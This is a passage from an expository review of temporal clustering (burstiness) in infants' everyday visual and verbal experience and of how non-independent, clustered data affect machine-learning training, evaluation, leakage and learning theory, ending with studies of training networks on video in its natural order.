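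The names were also clustered. People used the 40 names 678 times, or about 17 times each. If those uses had fallen at random across the 87 mealtimes, the average name would have come up in about 18% of them, or slightly fewer because some names are more common than others and some meals are longer. The average name actually came up in 7% of meals, so its uses were concentrated in a few of them, partly because families talk about different things. When a name came up at a meal where the object was also in view, people said it a mean of 3.4 times and a median of 2.

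When someone named an object during a meal, the object was in view at some point in that meal 74% of the time. This measure is generous, since the cup could have left the table ten minutes before anyone said "cup". *Assessing the alignment between infants' visual and linguistic experience* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) looked at individual moments instead, using a model that rates how well a picture matches a piece of text. Moments such as hearing "look at the ball" with a ball in view were rarer in the infants' videos than in modern machine-learning datasets.

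Clerkin and Smith propose that babies cope with hearing objects named so rarely by learning at two timescales. Over many meals, a baby builds a lasting memory of what cups look like without needing the word. When someone then says "cup" a few times during one meal, the baby only has to attach the word to that memory. Research on memory suggests that people can form such a link after one or a few experiences if one of the two items is already familiar. But the mealtime recordings include no test of what these babies learned.

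Bananas don't fit the proposal well. The babies rarely saw a banana at meals and rarely heard the word, yet in laboratory tests infants under one look at a picture of a banana when they hear "banana". Clerkin and Smith suggest that infants' existing memory may be of the taste, smell and feel of mashed banana. Babies may also see whole bananas outside mealtimes.

### The same cup again

Ramirez, Clerkin and colleagues (2025), in *A solution to generalized learning from small training sets*, used the same 87 mealtimes to identify which individual cup, chair or spoon the babies saw. Within one meal, the most frequent object made up 61% of its category's appearances on average, and the top three made up 92%. Across all of one baby's meals, the figures were 48% and 78%.

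The higher shares within a meal suggest that the same cup tends to stay on the table for a whole meal and that a different cup sometimes replaces it at the next. Part of the difference comes from sample size, because the most common item tends to have a larger share of a smaller sample.

Two images taken five seconds apart often look alike, so all this repetition might be near-copies. Ramirez and colleagues compared images of the same category from the same baby and linked the 10% of pairs with the most similar colours. About 20% of the images had no link to any other. That share rose to 50% when the researchers shuffled the labels that assigned images to babies and categories, and to 43% when they shuffled the labels in blocks of six consecutive images, about 30 seconds of video.

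Shuffling in blocks keeps neighbouring images together, so it should have preserved most of the links if they came only from images taken moments apart. Larger blocks gave similar results. The babies therefore also saw similar views of the same category at separate times. In computer experiments with very small training sets, Ramirez and colleagues found that a mixture of similar and very different images helped a model recognise new examples of a category.

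### How long a face stays in view

A cup on a table stays in view partly because nobody moves it. Faces move, and so do babies. Jayaraman and Smith (2018), in *Faces in early visual environments are persistent not just frequent*, measured how long a face stays in front of a baby, using 233 hours of head-camera video from 51 infants between three weeks and 15 months old. They took one frame every five seconds, which makes about 167,500 frames. (The paper's stated total, just over a million, is six times the sum of its own counts.)

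Jayaraman and Smith define a run as consecutive frames that show the same person's face. By the definition used for the Wikipedia editor's edits, a run is a burst with a five-second window. Most runs lasted a single frame, but a few were very long.

Infants under three months had a face in view for about 18 minutes of every hour, or 30% of the time. If their frames were in random order, a face in one frame would also be in the next at most 30% of the time, and fewer than 3% of runs would last four frames or more. In the actual order, about 17% did. By 12 to 15 months, faces were in view for about 10 minutes an hour, so fewer than 0.5% of runs would be that long in random order. The actual share was 5% to 10% in every group older than three months.

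Long runs were more likely than short ones to show a close-up, front view of one of the three people the baby saw most. Jayaraman and Smith suggest that this happens when adults put their faces in front of a young baby to play or provide care, though an older baby can turn or crawl away.

The paper reports how long faces stay in view but not how long they are absent, so these results cover only half of burstiness. A face could also leave and return between two sampled frames and still be counted as part of one run.

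### Common objects and clustered objects

The largest of these studies, *Quantifying infants' everyday experiences with objects* (Yang, Sepuri and colleagues, 2025), examines only frequency. It analysed 868 hours of video from BabyView, a collection of head-camera recordings of 31 children aged 5 to 36 months. Because there were 3.16 million frames to label, the study used an object-detection program. In a check of 100 frames, about 71% of the program's detections were correct, and it found about 81% of the objects that people had marked.

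A few categories, such as chairs and toys, appeared very often, while many others, such as penguins and vitamins, hardly appeared at all. But this skew does not show that objects are clustered in time, and Yang and colleagues did not measure clustering.

They did find that the mix of objects in view changes as children get older, as the mix of faces does. A child's visual experience would therefore not be identically distributed even without bursts.

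Children also tended to learn a word earlier if they often saw the object it names. This relationship disappeared once the analysis controlled for how often people say the word and how concrete its meaning is, so seeing the object may not be why children learn the word earlier.

### Talk about toys

In *The Temporal Structure of Parent Talk to Toddlers About Objects*, Slone, Abney and colleagues (2023) measured clustering directly. In their first study, 33 parents each played with a child aged one to two for an average of seven and a half minutes on a floor scattered with 24 toys. The researchers marked each utterance that referred to a toy, even if it didn't name the toy (as in "can you shake it"), and measured the time from the start of one reference to a toy to the start of the next.

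Parents said little or nothing about most of the toys. The analysis covers the 102 sequences with at least five gaps, or about three toys per family. In 79% of them, the burstiness parameter B was positive. (All values of B in this section include the correction for short sequences.) A typical parent talked about a toy in two clusters, with about two minutes between them. Each cluster had four or five utterances and lasted about 14 seconds.

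To describe the clusters, Slone and colleagues classed the longest quarter of all gaps as long and the rest as short. This rule divides any record into clusters, even a random one, so the relative lengths of the gaps are more informative than the clusters themselves. In a Poisson process, the average long gap would be about 4.4 times as long as the average short one. In the play sessions it was 17 times as long, at 71 seconds compared with 4. Combining toys that parents discussed at different rates would raise this ratio somewhat, but the researchers calculated B separately for each toy, and it also indicates clustering.

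Slone and colleagues used a chi-squared test to compare the 79% with an even split. Each family contributed about three sequences, but the test treats these related observations as independent, a problem that also arises with word counts in texts. The result doesn't depend on a few families, though, because the average parent had a positive B for 85% of the toys analysed.

The second study tested learning. Thirty parents and toddlers played at a small table with six unfamiliar objects that had invented names such as "zeebee" and "mapoo". An experimenter put out three objects for about 90 seconds, swapped them for the other three, and then repeated both rounds. The researchers measured gaps only within a round, so the periods when an object was off the table did not make talk about it look bursty.

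Talk was less clustered in this study, where B averaged 0.13, compared with 0.36 in the first. B was positive in 72% of 170 sequences. Parents typically talked about an object in three clusters of about 12 seconds, separated by about 32 seconds. The average long gap was only six times the average short one.

Right after the session, an experimenter asked the child to pick out each object by name from a tray of three, twice for each name. A name counted as learned only if the child chose correctly both times, which a child who was guessing would do one time in nine. The share of names learned was about 14 percentage points higher for objects the parent had talked about in a bursty way, after adjusting for the child's age and the amount of talk. When the researchers instead used the exact value of B to predict whether each name was learned, the relationship was in the same direction, but its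 statistical significance was borderline (p = 0.052).

This is a correlation, so the clustered talk may not have caused the learning. A toddler who likes a toy may keep coming back to it, and the parent may comment each time. The comments would then come in clusters, but the child might learn the name because of interest in the toy rather than the timing of the comments. Adjusting for the amount of talk doesn't rule this out, but an experiment that fixed in advance when the child hears each name could.

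### A day and a quarter of an hour

In *The Applications and Limitations of the Burstiness Metric*, Marasli and Montag (2025) asked whether B measures the same thing in recordings of different lengths. They used five daylong recordings of two children aged 10 to 12 months, and 193 transcripts of speech around two-year-olds from CHILDES, a public archive of children's conversations. The daylong recordings lasted about 7.7 hours each after the researchers removed silences of more than half an hour, while the CHILDES recordings averaged 14 minutes.

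For words that young children commonly learn, the average B was 0.33 over a day and 0.05 in the short recordings. A word's B in one collection did not predict its B in the other, with a correlation of −0.02 across 328 words. But word frequencies in the two collections had a correlation of 0.83.

Some of this difference comes from how much of the day a recording covers. A short recording may contain only a meal, with words for food coming up throughout. A daylong recording contains several meals with long stretches between them, so the same words appear in bursts.

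Silence also makes words look bursty, because the gaps between occurrences are measured in seconds and talk stops and starts. In one daylong recording, "you" occurs 1,926 times and has a B of 0.71, although it is useful in almost any conversation. Counting gaps in words, as Altmann and colleagues did for the online discussion group, would remove this effect. Words like "bananas", which occurred only 14 times and had the highest B in the same recording, at 0.97, would still look bursty.

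The correlation of −0.02 probably makes burstiness look less stable than it is. Many words occur only a few times in a 14-minute recording, and a B calculated from three or four gaps varies widely by chance, which would weaken any correlation. Function words such as "you" and "the" occur more often, so their scores should be more reliable, and the correlation for them was 0.32. The two collections also come from different families with children of different ages, so recording length may not be the only cause of the low correlation.

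Marasli and Montag also used B and word frequency to predict how many two-year-olds know each word. The coefficient for B was positive (0.29) with the short recordings and negative (−0.31) with the daylong ones. Neither coefficient is an overall effect, because the effect of B can vary with word frequency in both models, and the models explained only 7% and 12% of the differences between words. Marasli and Montag draw no conclusion about learning from these results. The change of sign shows that a researcher with only one kind of recording could easily reach a wrong conclusion.

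### How the recording window can reverse the sign of B

Marasli and Montag give the example of a word that a child hears every day, but only at breakfast. If someone says "porridge" once a minute from 8:00 to 8:09 each morning, the timing is the same every day, but B depends on how many days the recording covers.

| Length of recording | Gaps | B |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 9 of one minute | −1 |
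| Two days | 18 of one minute, 1 of almost 24 hours | 0.99 |
| Thirty days | 270 of one minute, 29 of almost 24 hours | 0.55 |

If the data cover one breakfast, all the gaps are equal. Adding a second breakfast introduces one very long gap, and the burstiness score rises almost to its maximum. Over a month, long gaps are no longer unusual, so the score falls again.

As in the list of images ordered by class, the long stretches at either end don't count as gaps. If we count both silent stretches in a recording that runs from midnight to midnight, the one-day score becomes about 0.7.

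### Why B does not capture massed and spaced practice

Psychologists who study learning have long compared massed practice, in which a learner meets the same item several times in a row, to spaced practice, in which the same number of repetitions is spread out with time for other things in between.

B does not distinguish massed from spaced repetition, because lengthening every gap by the same factor leaves B unchanged. Suppose a child hears one new word six times, once every second, and another six times, once every 30 seconds. The first word's repetitions are massed and the second's are spaced, but B is −1 for both because the gaps within each sequence are equal.

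In one daylong recording, Marasli and Montag found that some words with a negative B, such as "ladybugs" and "Mister Fish", were packed into one part of the day, while others, such as "every" and "working", were spread across it. Words with a positive B usually combined the two patterns, coming in several tight clusters with long gaps between them. Slone and colleagues likewise argue that experiments that compare massed and spaced practice may not match what children hear, which contains both.

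Marasli and Montag suggest developing a measure that also accounts for how widely a word's uses are spread across the recording. Including the time before the word's first use and after its last would be a start. Ten uses of a word at breakfast would then score about 0.7, while ten uses spaced evenly through the day would still score about −1.

### Spacing at different ages

Three experiments with young children compared massed repetition with gaps of about half a minute.

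In *Memory constraints on infants' cross-situational statistical learning*, Vlach and Johnson (2013) tested the youngest children, infants of 16 and 20 months. The infants saw two unfamiliar objects at a time and heard two new words, with nothing to indicate which word went with which object. They could learn the pairings only by noticing which object was always there when they heard a given word. Each word-object pair appeared six times, either in consecutive trials or with 26 seconds between appearances. At the end, the researchers played each word and measured whether the infant looked longer at the right object.

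Vlach, Ankowski and Sandhofer (2012), in *At the Same Time or Apart in Time?*, made the task easier by naming one kind of object at a time. Two-year-olds saw four objects with the same shape but different colours and textures, all given the same name, such as "fep". They then had to choose a new fep from four objects. The four named objects appeared either one right after another or 30 seconds apart, with play dough or puzzles in between. Vlach, Sandhofer and Kornell (2008), in *The spacing effect in children's memory and category induction*, had used a similar method with three-year-olds.

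| Age | Time of test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 16 months | Immediately | Learned massed pairs but not spaced ones |
| 20 months | Immediately | Learned both |
| 2 years | Immediately | No significant difference |
| 2 years | After 15 minutes | Spaced better, massed no better than guessing |
| 3 years | After 3 minutes | Spaced better |

The results suggest that spacing hurts the youngest children and helps older ones. A 16-month-old may forget a word completely in 26 seconds and have to start again each time. An older child forgets only partly, and Vlach and colleagues suggest that the effort of recalling the earlier objects strengthens the memory. Forgetting colours and textures may also help the child notice the shape that the objects share.

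But the rows differ in task as well as age. The infants had to work out which word went with which object, while the older children saw each object named directly. The two-year-olds' results also depended on when they were tested. Another group of two-year-olds, who saw all four objects at once, did better than any other group on the immediate test but no better than guessing after 15 minutes.

The groups had only 12 to 18 children each, and Knabe and Vlach (2020) note in *When are Difficulties Desirable for Children?* that very few spacing studies have included children under six. Longer gaps may also have different effects. The review *Spacing Repetitions Over Long Timescales* (2017) describes an experiment in which four-year-olds heard ten sentences with an unfamiliar grammatical construction. Those who heard them over five days learned the construction much better than those who heard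 them in one session, even on an immediate test.

These experiments fit only part of Slone and colleagues' explanation of their result. Slone and colleagues argue that repetition within a cluster helps a toddler work out which object a word refers to, and that the gaps between clusters help the toddler remember it for longer. The first part agrees with the finding that 16-month-olds needed massed repetition. But Slone and colleagues tested the toddlers straight after playing, and two-year-olds tested straight away in the laboratory gained nothing from gaps of about the same length. Testing the toddlers on the names again a day later would show whether the gaps help them remember.

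An experiment with adults comes closer to the clustered schedules of ordinary talk. Tong, Knabe and Vlach (2025), in *Spacing Meets Cross-Situational Word Learning*, taught 24 invented words over four days, using ambiguous trials like those in the infant study. Each word came up six times. The massed schedule put all six in one session. The other five schedules put three in each of two sessions, a varying number of days apart.

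A week later, 54 of the adults chose between two objects for each word. They were right 69% of the time for words on the two best schedules, which had intermediate gaps. For words on the massed schedule and the longest-gap schedule, they were right 53% of the time, which was not significantly better than guessing. The massed result is hard to interpret, because adults who saw the massed words on the first day still remembered some of them, while those who saw them on the last day did not.

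All five divided schedules consist of two clusters with a long gap between them, so B would be close to 1 for each and could not have distinguished the schedules that adults remembered best from the one they had forgotten after a week.

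## A shuffled image dataset and what independent sampling guarantees

A baby's head camera records the same cup in frame after frame, unlike the image collections that researchers use to train and compare object-recognition models. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes a small, popular collection of 60,000 images, each 32 pixels square, with exactly 6,000 in each of ten classes, such as frogs, ships and trucks. The 10,000 test images include 1,000 chosen at random from each class, and the 50,000 training images come in random order. A companion set, CIFAR-100, has 100 classes of 600 images each.

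ImageNet is much larger. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) describe in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* how they built the competition version, which has 1,000 classes and about 1.28 million training images. They collected the images class by class. For whippets, they queried search engines with terms such as "whippet" and "whippet dog", and translations into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. They then showed the results to paid workers and kept an image only if a convincing majority agreed that it contained a whippet. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) points out that the search query fixes the proposed label before anyone checks the image.

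The collectors also decide how common each class is. ImageNet has between 732 and 1,300 training images per class, whereas how often cups appear in a baby's video depends on how the family lives.

### Shuffling

A training program usually makes many full passes, called epochs, through the collection. Most theory assumes that the program draws each image at random from the full collection and then puts it back. In practice, programs commonly shuffle the collection before each epoch and then work through it in order, as Liu (2026) notes in *Random Reshuffling Dominates Stochastic Gradient Descent*.

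Shuffling only approximates independent sampling. Drawing 50,000 times from CIFAR-10 with replacement would miss about 37% of the training images and repeat many others, while a shuffled epoch contains each image exactly once, so the first 49,999 images determine the last. From one image to the next, though, the two methods barely differ, as with the list of 1,000 images.

An independent stream has almost exactly the burstiness of a Poisson process. If a class has frequency p, the gap to its next image is k with probability p(1 − p)^(k − 1). The mean gap is 1/p and the standard deviation is √(1 − p)/p, so

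B = (√(1 − p) − 1)/(√(1 − p) + 1) ≈ −p/4.

B is −0.026 for a CIFAR-10 class and about −0.00025 for an ImageNet class. It is slightly negative because a gap can't be shorter than one image, while gaps in a Poisson process can be arbitrarily short.

In a shuffled dataset where one image in ten is a frog, the gaps between frogs vary widely. One frog in ten comes directly after another frog, and about 4% of the gaps are longer than 30 images. Chan and colleagues write that classes in standard supervised training "recur with uniform regularity", but this is true only of their average rate.

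### Averages and effective sample size

Independent sampling guarantees that averages become more precise at a known rate. If n independent measurements each have variance σ², their average has variance σ²/n. Suppose a model labels 90% of 10,000 independent test images correctly. If each result is scored 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect, its variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so the standard error of the accuracy is √(0.09/10,000), or 0.3 percentage points.

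Now suppose the 10,000 images are frames from video clips. Each clip has m frames, and any two frames in the same clip have correlation r. The variance of the sum of all n measurements is the sum of their variances, nσ², plus the covariances between them. Each frame has m − 1 others in its clip, and each of these pairings adds rσ², for a total of n(m − 1)rσ². Frames from different clips add nothing. Dividing by n² gives

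Var(average) = (σ²/n)(1 + (m − 1)r).

The effective sample size is the number of independent frames that would give the same variance:

n_eff = n/(1 + (m − 1)r).

For 100 clips of 100 frames with r = 0.5, the divisor is 1 + 99 × 0.5 = 50.5, so 10,000 frames give about as much precision as 198 independent ones. The standard error of the accuracy rises from 0.3 to 2.1 percentage points. For the same r, the effective sample size of 10,000 frames depends heavily on how many clips they come from.

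| Clips | Frames per clip | Equivalent independent frames |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1,818 |
| 100 | 100 | 198 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 20 |

Filming each clip for longer hardly helps. One frame from each of 100 clips is equivalent to 100 independent frames, and ten from each are equivalent to 182, but the total can't exceed 200 however many frames each clip has.

Medical researchers use the same formula when they study patients from the same clinics. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in primary care patients with type 2 diabetes* defines r as the variance between clusters divided by the sum of the variances between and within clusters. If all patients within each clinic were identical, r would be 1, and measuring more than one patient per clinic would add no information.

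The value of r depends on what we average. Two frames of the same cup may look nearly identical, yet a model may label one correctly and the other wrongly. *Margin Certificates for Voting Classifiers under Mixing Dependence* (2026) simulates a stream with eight hidden clusters, where a fixed classifier's error rate depends on the cluster and lies between 20% and 60%. If these rates are spread uniformly over that range and errors within a cluster are otherwise independent, the correlation between two errors in the same cluster is only about 0.06. With clips of 100 frames, 10,000 frames would then be equivalent to about 1,500 independent ones.

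Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measured the effect on tests of language models. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Allowing for correlations between questions on the same passage made the standard error 3.05 times as large, so the test was about as precise as one with 1,030 independent questions. On RACE-H, another reading test, the same correction increased the standard error by 10%, making its 3,498 questions equivalent to about 2,900 independent ones.

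### Mini-batch gradients

A neural network learns by making many small changes to its weights. For given weights w, the gradient ∇ℓᵢ(w) is the direction in which the error on image i rises fastest, and training moves the weights the opposite way. The full gradient is the average over all N training images:

G(w) = (1/N) Σ ∇ℓᵢ(w).

Computing it for every small step would be slow, so stochastic gradient descent averages the gradients of a mini-batch of b random images instead. Every image is equally likely to fill each place in the batch, so the expected value of the batch gradient g, given the current weights, is the full gradient:

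E[g | w] = G(w).

The estimate g is unbiased. A single batch may point in a poor direction, but the deviations don't systematically favour any class.

Shuffling without replacement breaks this guarantee slightly. As *Random Shuffling Beats SGD Only After Many Epochs on Ill-Conditioned Problems* (2021) explains, the weights partway through an epoch depend on the images already used, and those images can't come up again until the next epoch. But because each epoch uses every image exactly once, deviations tend to cancel within it. *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* (2026) gives errors after T steps proportional to 1/T for sampling with replacement and n/T² for reshuffling, where n is the number of images. Constants aside, these are equal after one epoch of single-image steps, and reshuffling has a tenth of the error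 after ten epochs.

Earlier guarantees for reshuffling required step sizes far smaller than those used in practice. Liu proved that, for smooth convex problems, reshuffling's guaranteed convergence rate is never worse than that of sampling with replacement, at any reasonable step size and after any number of epochs. The proof doesn't cover neural networks, because training them is not a convex problem.

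Clustered order harms training far more. If CIFAR-10 is sorted by class, the first 5,000 training images are all aeroplanes. The gradient for each batch of these images comes only from aeroplanes, so every step pushes the model towards answering "aeroplane". Video in its natural order has a milder form of this problem.

If the program instead picks a whole clip at random for each batch, the gradient is unbiased when averaged over the choice of clip. But if gradients within a clip also have a correlation of 0.5, a batch of 100 frames estimates the gradient only about as precisely as two independent frames would.

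Shuffling the frames of all the clips together solves both problems, but only for the frames already collected. The batch gradient is again an almost unbiased estimate of the average gradient over those 10,000 frames. The frames still come from only 100 clips, so their average may differ considerably from the average over all the kitchens a camera might film.

### Held-out images and leakage

To estimate how often a model will be wrong in future, researchers usually set aside some labelled images at random and test the model on them. This works if the test images are independent of the training images and of one another, and come from the same distribution as future images. The expected test error then equals the expected future error, and Hoeffding's inequality limits how far apart they are likely to be:

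P(|test error − future error| > ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²).

With 10,000 test images, the chance of a difference above 1.4 percentage points is at most 4%, whatever the model.

Suppose, however, that a researcher trains on a random 80% of the frames from 100 clips and tests on the rest. At least one neighbouring frame is in the training set for 96% of the test frames that have a frame on both sides. This problem, called leakage, means a model can succeed by remembering the clip, even if it cannot recognise a new cup.

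*E-Waste-Bench* (2026), a collection of images of data-center hardware, groups near-duplicates by comparing 64-bit image fingerprints. A random split would leave 75% of test images with a near-duplicate from the same group in the training set. Keeping each group on one side of the split reduces this share to zero.

*The frame-level leakage trap* (Woo, 2026) measured the effect on scores using an animated film with 23 scenes and models that had to separate the colours of surfaces from the lighting. Splitting the film by frame instead of by scene raised the models' scores by 1.6 to 2.0 decibels, equivalent to reducing squared error by about 31% to 37%. With longer training, the inflation exceeded 10 decibels, or a factor of ten in squared error, as one would expect if the models were increasingly memorising the scenes.

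Even CIFAR contains some leakage. Barz and Denzler (2019), in *Do We Train on Test Data?*, found that 3.3% of CIFAR-10's test images and 10% of CIFAR-100's have near-duplicates in the training or test set. One network had an error rate of 26.1% on the full CIFAR-100 test set but 2.9% on test images with duplicates in the training set. When Barz and Denzler replaced the duplicates with new images, the average error of six networks rose by 0.41 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 2.73 on CIFAR-100. The ranking of the networks hardly changed, so the duplicates had distorted the error rates more than the comparisons between networks.

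Estimates of the number of duplicates depend on the definition. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018) counts about 8% of CIFAR-10's test images as near-duplicates, because it includes any pair that shows the same object in the same pose.

Overlap doesn't always visibly inflate test scores. Regmi and Jha (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Video Capsule Endoscopy*, studied images from a swallowable camera that films the gut. Seven source videos appeared in both the official training and test sets and supplied about 22% of the test frames. Leaving those frames out changed the score of Regmi and Jha's own model from 0.442 to 0.456, on a scale where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The difference is within the variation between training runs, and removing the videos also changed the mix of classes, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the overlap.

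*Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (2026) finds that the test set is not independent of the training set in 41 of the 128 datasets in a widely used time series archive. The right way to split data depends on what the model is for. If a model has to recognise hand movements in new people, all recordings of one person belong in the same set. A model that has to identify a known person needs recordings of that person in both sets, but from separate sessions.

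Repeating a random split many times doesn't reveal the problem, because every repetition mixes data from the same clips, people or periods across the split. Splitting by group reveals it, but only if there are enough groups. In the gut videos, five rare conditions came from only one or two training videos each. Regmi and Jha kept these videos in the training set, so their grouped validation set could not measure performance on those conditions.

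### Rebalancing the classes

Data collected without a quota for each class are usually unbalanced. Ways to compensate include showing the model images of rare classes more often (oversampling), giving errors on those images more weight, adjusting the model's scores for how common each class is, and retraining only the last layer of the network on balanced data.

None of these methods adds independent examples. All the training frames of ulcers in the gut videos come from a single recording, so showing each frame ten times only trains the model more on that recording. Oversampling before splitting the data also causes leakage, because copies of one image can end up in both the training and held-out data.

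Adding sources can improve a model even when repeating similar images can't. Regmi and Jha limited each class to 200 training frames and compared frames from at most four videos per class with frames from at most eight. The total stayed at 2,010 frames, but 17 of 19 models improved with the eight-video limit. Only five of the 11 classes had more than four videos, so the training data changed only for those five. If r were 0.5 for one of these classes, 200 frames from four videos would be equivalent to about 8 independent frames, and 200 from eight videos to about 15.

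Rebalancing also makes the training distribution differ from the distribution in real use. Suppose a condition occurs in 1% of real images but in half of a rebalanced training set, and a well-calibrated model gives a certain image a 90% chance of showing it, or odds of 9 to 1. In real use the prior odds are 1 to 99 rather than 1 to 1, so the odds for that image fall to 9 to 99, a probability of about 8%. Accuracy on a balanced test set therefore doesn't estimate accuracy in real use, although the model's probabilities can be corrected if the real frequencies are known.

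### Mixing and blocking

Many streams don't divide neatly into clips. For these, learning theory relies on mixing conditions, which describe how quickly dependence fades with distance. Let A be any event in the data so far, and B any event at least k steps later. The coefficient α(k) is the largest difference between P(A and B) and P(A)P(B), which is zero if the past and future are independent. A stream is α-mixing if α(k) shrinks to zero as k grows.

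Most of the learning results use a stricter coefficient, β(k). For each possible past, consider the largest change that knowing it makes to the probability of any event at least k steps ahead. β(k) is the average of these changes over possible pasts. *A statistical measure of trust in generative AI* (2026) notes that 2α(k) is never larger than β(k), so every β-mixing stream is also α-mixing.

For example, a video might show one of ten equally common objects at a time. At each new frame, the camera has a 99% chance of staying on the same object and otherwise picks one of the ten at random. The sequence of objects is a Markov chain because the next object depends only on the current one. Here β(k) is 0.9 × 0.99^k, which is 0.33 after 100 frames and about 0.00004 after 1,000.

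Blocking uses this decline to turn dependent data into nearly independent data. *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift* (2026) credits Yu with introducing the method to learning theory in 1994. *Effective Sample Size and Generalization Bounds for Temporal Networks* (2025) uses a simple version that keeps only widely spaced examples. If B examples remain, spaced k steps apart, they can be matched with an independent sample that differs from them with probability at most (B − 1)β(k).

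Keeping every thousandth frame from a million frames of the example video leaves 1,000, and the probability of a difference is at most about 4%. Any guarantee for 1,000 independent images therefore applies to the kept frames, with about 4 percentage points added to its chance of failure.

Other versions of blocking use all the data but still commonly divide the sample size by the block length, which can be too pessimistic. In the example video, frames k apart have correlation 0.99^k, which multiplies the variance of an average by 1 + 2(0.99 + 0.99² + …) = 199. A million frames are therefore equivalent to about 5,000 independent ones for estimating how often a cup is in view, five times as many as blocking gave.

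*Estimation of a regression function from dependent data* (2026) extends these methods to neural networks with more parameters than they need, trained by gradient descent on data whose β(k) declines exponentially. Its main tool replaces n with roughly n/(log n)², or about 5,200 for a million examples, ignoring constants.

Theory also covers stochastic gradient descent when the training examples follow a Markov chain. Each gradient is then biased towards whatever is currently in view. But a frame far enough ahead is nearly independent of the current weights, and if the steps are small, the weights will not have changed much by the time it arrives, which limits the bias.

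The relevant distance is the mixing time, usually defined as the number of steps after which no event's probability differs from its long-run value by more than 1/4, whatever the starting point. The mixing time of the example video is 128 frames. *A Short and Unified Convergence Analysis of the SAG, SAGA, and IAG* (2026) notes that the guarantees for stochastic gradient descent generally worsen by a factor of the mixing time, so the same guarantee would require about 128 times as many steps for this video.

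Such results usually assume that the model doesn't influence what it sees next. *High-Probability PL-SGD with Markovian Noise* (2026) makes this assumption explicit. A robot that used its own predictions to decide where to point its camera would violate it.

### When dependence costs almost nothing

Dividing the sample size by the block length is only right in the worst case. Ziemann, Tu and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Rates in Dependent Learning Theory*, describe that case as a stream in which every data point appears k times in a row. For models fitted by minimising squared error, they proved that the loss can largely disappear once there are enough data. With d parameters, the main part of the squared error, with probability 1 − δ, is at most of the order of

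V × (d + log(1/δ))/n.

The full n appears here, not n divided by a block length. Slow mixing affects only an additional term that shrinks faster as n grows.

V measures how much the noise, multiplied by functions of the inputs, varies when summed over the stream. For example, suppose a researcher fits a line y = ax, where x is the brightness of a room and y is the reading of a light meter. The data are 100 clips of 100 frames, and brightness is constant within each clip, so inputs from the same clip are perfectly correlated. If the meter has a new random error with variance σ² in every frame, the fitted slope has variance σ²/Σxᵢ², the same as with 10,000 independent frames with the same brightness values. If the meter has one random error per clip, the readings within a clip are identical, and the slope is only as precise as it would be with one frame from each clip.

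The proof still uses blocks, but it applies Bernstein's inequality to their totals. This inequality uses the variance of each total, so independent noise within a block can cancel out. Hoeffding's inequality uses only the largest possible total, which grows with block length even if the frames in the block are independent.

The theorem requires that the data mix fast enough and that the set of candidate models either be convex or contain the true relationship. The models must also satisfy a condition that rules out functions that are small on average but extremely large on rare inputs. Many common cases qualify, including linear regression with well-behaved inputs and any finite set of models.

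Object recognition in video may benefit less. If a cup is partly hidden or mislabeled throughout a clip, the same error recurs in every frame, as with the meter that has one error per clip. The theorem also concerns fitting a model, so it doesn't make a test score from 100 clips any more precise.

### A distribution that drifts

The mixing results above mostly assume that the distribution is stationary, meaning that it stays the same over time even though nearby items are related. Under that assumption, averaging over more clips gives a more accurate estimate, but if the distribution drifts, adding clips may make the estimate worse.

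Suppose cups are in view in 5% of frames from January to June and 15% from July to December. The average for the year is 10%, and adding more cameras makes this estimate very precise. But if the later rate continues, cups will be in view in 15% of frames the following January. Shuffling the year's frames before splitting them hides the change, because the training and test sets then both have cups in about 10% of frames. Training on the earlier months and testing on the last ones would reveal it.

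Regmi and Jha's models were tested on images from a hospital in India, which came from a different distribution. The best of the 19 scored only 0.207, less than half of what Regmi and Jha's model had scored on the original test set, although the new test covered eight classes instead of 11. Splitting the original videos more carefully would have given a more accurate estimate of performance on similar recordings, but it could not have shown how the models would perform at another hospital.

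A short record can make the two problems hard to tell apart. If a suitcase stays in view for a week, a two-week video seems to show a permanent change in the objects around the house. In a ten-year video of the same house, that week is one of many clusters in a distribution that may be stable.

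## A network trained on video in its natural order

A robot that learns as it films can't shuffle its video frames, because shuffling requires the whole recording. It has to learn from the frames in the order they arrive, in long runs of nearly identical pictures.

In *Learning from One Continuous Video Stream*, Carreira, King and colleagues (2023) tested how well standard networks learn from video in its natural order. They joined thousands of videos end to end into two long streams, one from head-mounted cameras in daily life and one from cameras moving around indoor rooms. At each step, the network saw four frames, or 0.16 seconds of video, and predicted four later ones. On the indoor stream, it also predicted how far away each point would be or what kind of object it would belong to. The researchers scored the predictions on the stream the network was learning from and on separate videos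 where its weights stayed fixed.

Adam, the usual optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes), worked well on shuffled video but poorly on ordered video. Carreira and colleagues then switched to a different optimiser and changed the weights less often. Before training on ordered video, they also trained the network to predict future frames in shuffled videos. The table shows how well the network labelled objects 0.16 seconds ahead, scored from 0 to 100 by the overlap between predicted and true regions.

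| Training | Training stream | New videos |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled, one example at a time, standard setup | 37.6 | 30.2 |
| In order, one example at a time, adjusted setup | 46.3 | 31.2 |
| Shuffled, 16 examples at a time, standard setup | 49.5 | 39.8 |
| Guessing from the previous answer, without seeing the video | 54.7 | – |

Carreira and colleagues conclude that learning from video in its natural order can match learning from shuffled examples shown one at a time. But the first two rows differ in setup as well as order. The adjusted setup did even better on shuffled video than on video in its natural order, so training in order still reduced performance.

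### The same London walk in three arrangements

Martinović, Knobel and Asano (2026), in *I Have a Stream*, changed only the order of the training data. They used a video of a 12-hour walk through London and trained the network by masked reconstruction, hiding 75% of each frame and having the network fill in the missing parts. They then trained it further on labelled street scenes and measured the same kind of overlap score.

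For the ordered version, the program slides a window of 2,048 frames (about nine minutes) along the video, one frame at a time. Each update uses a random quarter of the frames in the window. Consecutive batches are therefore similar, and so are the frames within each batch. To separate these effects, Martinović and colleagues also shuffled all the frames once and slid a window along the shuffled list. Consecutive batches still overlapped almost completely, but each contained scenes from the whole walk.

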